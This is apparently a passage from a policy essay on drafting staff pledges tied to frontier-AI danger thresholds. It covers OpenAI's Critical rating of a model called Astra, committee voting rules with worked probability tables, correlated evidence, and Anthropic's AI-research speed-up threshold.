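Signers could have made a stronger case with Astra, since OpenAI itself eventually rated that model Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, so some staff had been using the model under weaker controls until then.

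If "meets" in the pledge refers to a model's real abilities, OpenAI may have used a Critical model without the required safeguards in or before early August. The company could answer that the Astra of early August was less capable than the version it rated on 1 September, or that nobody could have known it was Critical. If "meets" refers to the lab's announcement, the trigger never occurred, because OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient by the time it announced the rating.

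OpenAI was also rewriting the policy that defines Critical, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. A pledge tied to the policy in force on the day the pledge opened, as suggested earlier, would not have been affected by the rewrite.

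### Fifteen voters

A committee's voting rule also affects how often it is wrong. Suppose a panel has 15 members, like a full swap committee, and each of them is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of n members are right is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n.

Here p is the chance that one member is right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. For example, there are 455 ways to choose 12 members out of 15, so the chance that exactly 12 are right is 455 × 0.7¹² × 0.3³, or about 17%. The chances for 13, 14 and 15 are about 9%, 3% and 0.5%. If the event is real, the panel therefore has only about a 30% chance of reaching the 12 votes that an 80% rule requires.

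With a simple majority of eight votes, the panel catches a real event 95% of the time. If no event has occurred, a member votes yes only by mistake, so the probability of a yes vote is 0.3 instead of 0.7. The panel then raises a false alarm 5% of the time with a simple majority and about 0.01% of the time with the 80% rule.

The 80% rule thus almost eliminates false alarms, at the price of leaving about 70% of real events without a yes. In nearly all of those cases the panel simply fails to decide. Sending them to three reviewers, any two of whom can settle the question, changes the results:

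| Voting rule | Real events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (8 of 15) | 95% | 5% |
| 80% rule (12 of 15), no referral | 30% | 0.01% |
| 80% rule, then three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time | 85% | 15% |
| 80% rule, then three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time | 93% | 7% |
| 80% rule, then three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time | 98% | 2% |

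Referral catches most of the triggers that would otherwise be missed, but it brings back false alarms. If the reviewers are no more accurate than the members, the combination misses more triggers and raises more false alarms than a simple majority, because it replaces a 9–6 vote with the opinions of three people. Each reviewer has to be right about 84% of the time for the combination to match the simple majority. That is plausible if reviewers have more time, more expertise and no stake in the answer. On these assumptions, drafters who can't find such reviewers would do better to let eight votes decide.

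### When everyone relies on the same evidence

The assumption that members err independently is the weakest part of this calculation. Until 26 August, most of what the public knew about the July incident came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's account was misleading on some point, it would have misled all 15 members.

Now suppose the shared evidence in the example is misleading in one case out of five. Each member is right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, so members are still right 70% of the time on average (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%).

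| | Independent errors | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority: real events caught | 95% | 81% |
| Simple majority: false alarms | 5% | 19% |
| 80% rule: real events caught | 30% | 52% |
| 80% rule: false alarms | 0.01% | 6% |

The 80% rule catches more real events than before because members now tend to agree, but false alarms become about 650 times as common because members also agree when they are wrong. Adding members hardly helps, since even a panel of thousands deciding by simple majority would be right only about 80% of the time.

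A second source of evidence helps more than extra votes. In July, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself before it knew whose models were responsible, so its account could serve as a check on OpenAI's. Members should also write down their votes before they hear anyone else's. Informal polls reportedly preceded some swap committee votes, which makes a near-unanimous result less informative than it looks.

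### How sure signers need to be

The right voting rule depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed trigger. By the formula given earlier, signers should act once the probability of the event exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed trigger. The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 20% if a missed trigger is four times as bad.

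Suppose two signers at OpenAI read everything published by the end of July and agree that there is a 40% chance that the research model was Critical. Stopping work has an expected loss of 0.6F, because there is a 60% chance of a false alarm, and carrying on has an expected loss of 0.4M. The signers disagree about how M compares with F, so they would act differently. One thinks M = F, which makes the expected loss from carrying on 0.4F, so that signer should carry on. The other thinks M = 4F, which makes it 1.6F, so she should stop.

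The rule can also be stated as a number of votes. If members again err independently, and a signer thinks before the vote that the event is as likely as not, each yes vote multiplies the odds that the event occurred by 7/3 and each no vote divides them by 7/3. The probability that it occurred is then 70% after an 8–7 vote (yes votes first), 30% after 7–8, and 7% after 6–9. If M = F, signers should stop work when at least eight members vote yes. If M = 4F, seven yes votes are enough, even though a majority of the panel voted no.

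A 12–3 vote would raise the probability to 99.95%. Requiring 12 votes, with no referral, makes sense only if a false alarm is hundreds of times as bad as a missed trigger, and few people who sign such a pledge would think so. A high threshold is easier to defend when the voters share evidence. In the example where that evidence is misleading one time in five, the probability after a 12–3 vote is only about 85%.

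A threshold of seven votes may be right in theory, but signers might not act on a finding that most of the panel rejected. The pledge could get a similar result by asking members whether there was at least a 20% chance that the model was Critical, rather than whether it was, and letting a simple majority decide.

### "Observed or expected"

OpenAI itself used a low standard of proof when it began to restrict Astra. It said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical, and it acted on that basis without claiming that this was even probable. By the same standard, the July research model would almost certainly have qualified within days of the disclosure, because nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that it was Critical and OpenAI had not publicly done so. A forecast can also be enough, since the policy requires extra safeguards during development for models that "have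 reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical.

Anthropic's case shows how much such wording can matter. Its safety policy has a threshold for the speed of AI research, which the company described as twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In that version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

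METR's own assessment, published on 5 November, put the pace on well-defined tasks at roughly double. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also tentatively attributed only about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If a threshold counted only that part, a doubling would count as a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If a panel had been asked whether anyone had *observed* a doubling, it could have defended either answer.

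Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

One pledge tied to this threshold might be triggered when a lab "has observed" a doubling, and another when it "has observed or expects" one. On 10 November, Anthropic's statement would have triggered only the second. Arguably that pledge should have taken effect in August, since a speed-up of 1.97 needed to grow by less than 2% to reach two, and Anthropic had little reason to expect AI's help with research to stop improving.

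"Expects" also needs a time limit. Most frontier labs expect to build much more powerful models eventually, so without a time limit the pledge could fall due on the day it opens. Drafters could write "expects within six months" and specify whose forecast counts. Anthropic published its conclusion, but if a lab kept its forecasts private, the panel would have to make its own.
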